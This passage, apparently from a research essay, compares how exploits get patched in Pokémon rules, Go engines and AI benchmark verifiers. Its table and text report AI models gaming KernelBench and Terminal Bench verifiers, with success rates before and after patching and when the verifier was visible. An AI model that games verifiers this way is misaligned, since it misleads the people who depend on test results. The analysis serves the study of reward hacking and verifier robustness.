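| Baton Pass, third generation | Rules | Players | Six restrictions | Passing Speed still disputed | Lost some combinations |
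| Go | Player | Trained adversaries | 9 | New adversary won 81% at 512 visits | No moves forbidden |
| KernelBench, June | Verifier | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 0% of a fixed set of attacks | Nothing accepted until relaxed, then 98% |
| Terminal Bench, June | Verifier | Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 10 | 39% hinted, 17% unhinted | Acceptance fell from 76% to 65% |
| Terminal Bench, October | Verifier and its inputs | GPT-5.6-Luna | Up to 15 | 12% unhinted, 63% with sight of the verifier | Acceptance fell from 93% to 91% |
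| MiMo-V2.6 | Training tasks | Hack agent, then the models in training | Until the agent found nothing | Under 2% of training attempts | – |
| Simulated regulations | Rules | Model in training | 100 | New loopholes until the end | Unclear |

(The June figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the October figures for Claude Opus 5.)

The results depend heavily on how much a single patch covers. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the June study used the same verifier, so a patch for one could protect the others. The first task's final verifier contained defences that fixers had developed on 13 other tasks, but none developed on the first task. Terminal Bench tasks have different verifiers, so fewer patches carry over. Separating the verifier worked on many tasks at once because it removed the access that a family of attacks needed, much as banning Baton Pass removed every strategy that used it. Patches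 in the Go and regulation experiments often covered little more than the example that had prompted them.

Part of the difference comes from how hard each group looked for remaining exploits. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the final Go defender only against the first eight adversaries, they would have reported that it almost always won. They found its weakness by training a new adversary against it. The June result on KernelBench is closer to the easier test, because the attacks stayed the same while the verifier improved. The October study tested its verifier harder by letting Opus see it and make new attempts, and 81 percent of Opus's attacks on KernelBench succeeded. The two studies used different attackers and patched the verifier separately, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a result of zero is much weaker evidence when the attacker can't respond to the patch.

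These attacks may give a better idea of what a model could eventually find through long training, even though they relied on seeing the verifier, which models don't normally see during a test. Neither study checked this by training a model against its patched verifiers.

The groups also differed in how well they protected legitimate play. Zeng and colleagues' checks on patches let a few more attacks through but allowed many more honest solutions to pass. With the checks, patching reduced the success rate of attackers who could see the verifier to 63.1 percent, and 91.2 percent of honest attempts passed. Without any checks, the figures were 57.5 and 71.2 percent. Smogon's council made the opposite choice with Baton Pass, giving up the move's legitimate uses to end the exploits.

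Finally, designers could make some repairs exactly and others only by trial and error. A team builder can reject every team that contains Baton Pass, and a verifier can check every timed result. KataGo's developers, however, cannot write directly into its neural network that a ring of stones can be captured. They can only supply more examples and hope that it learns the general idea, which human beginners pick up from a short explanation.
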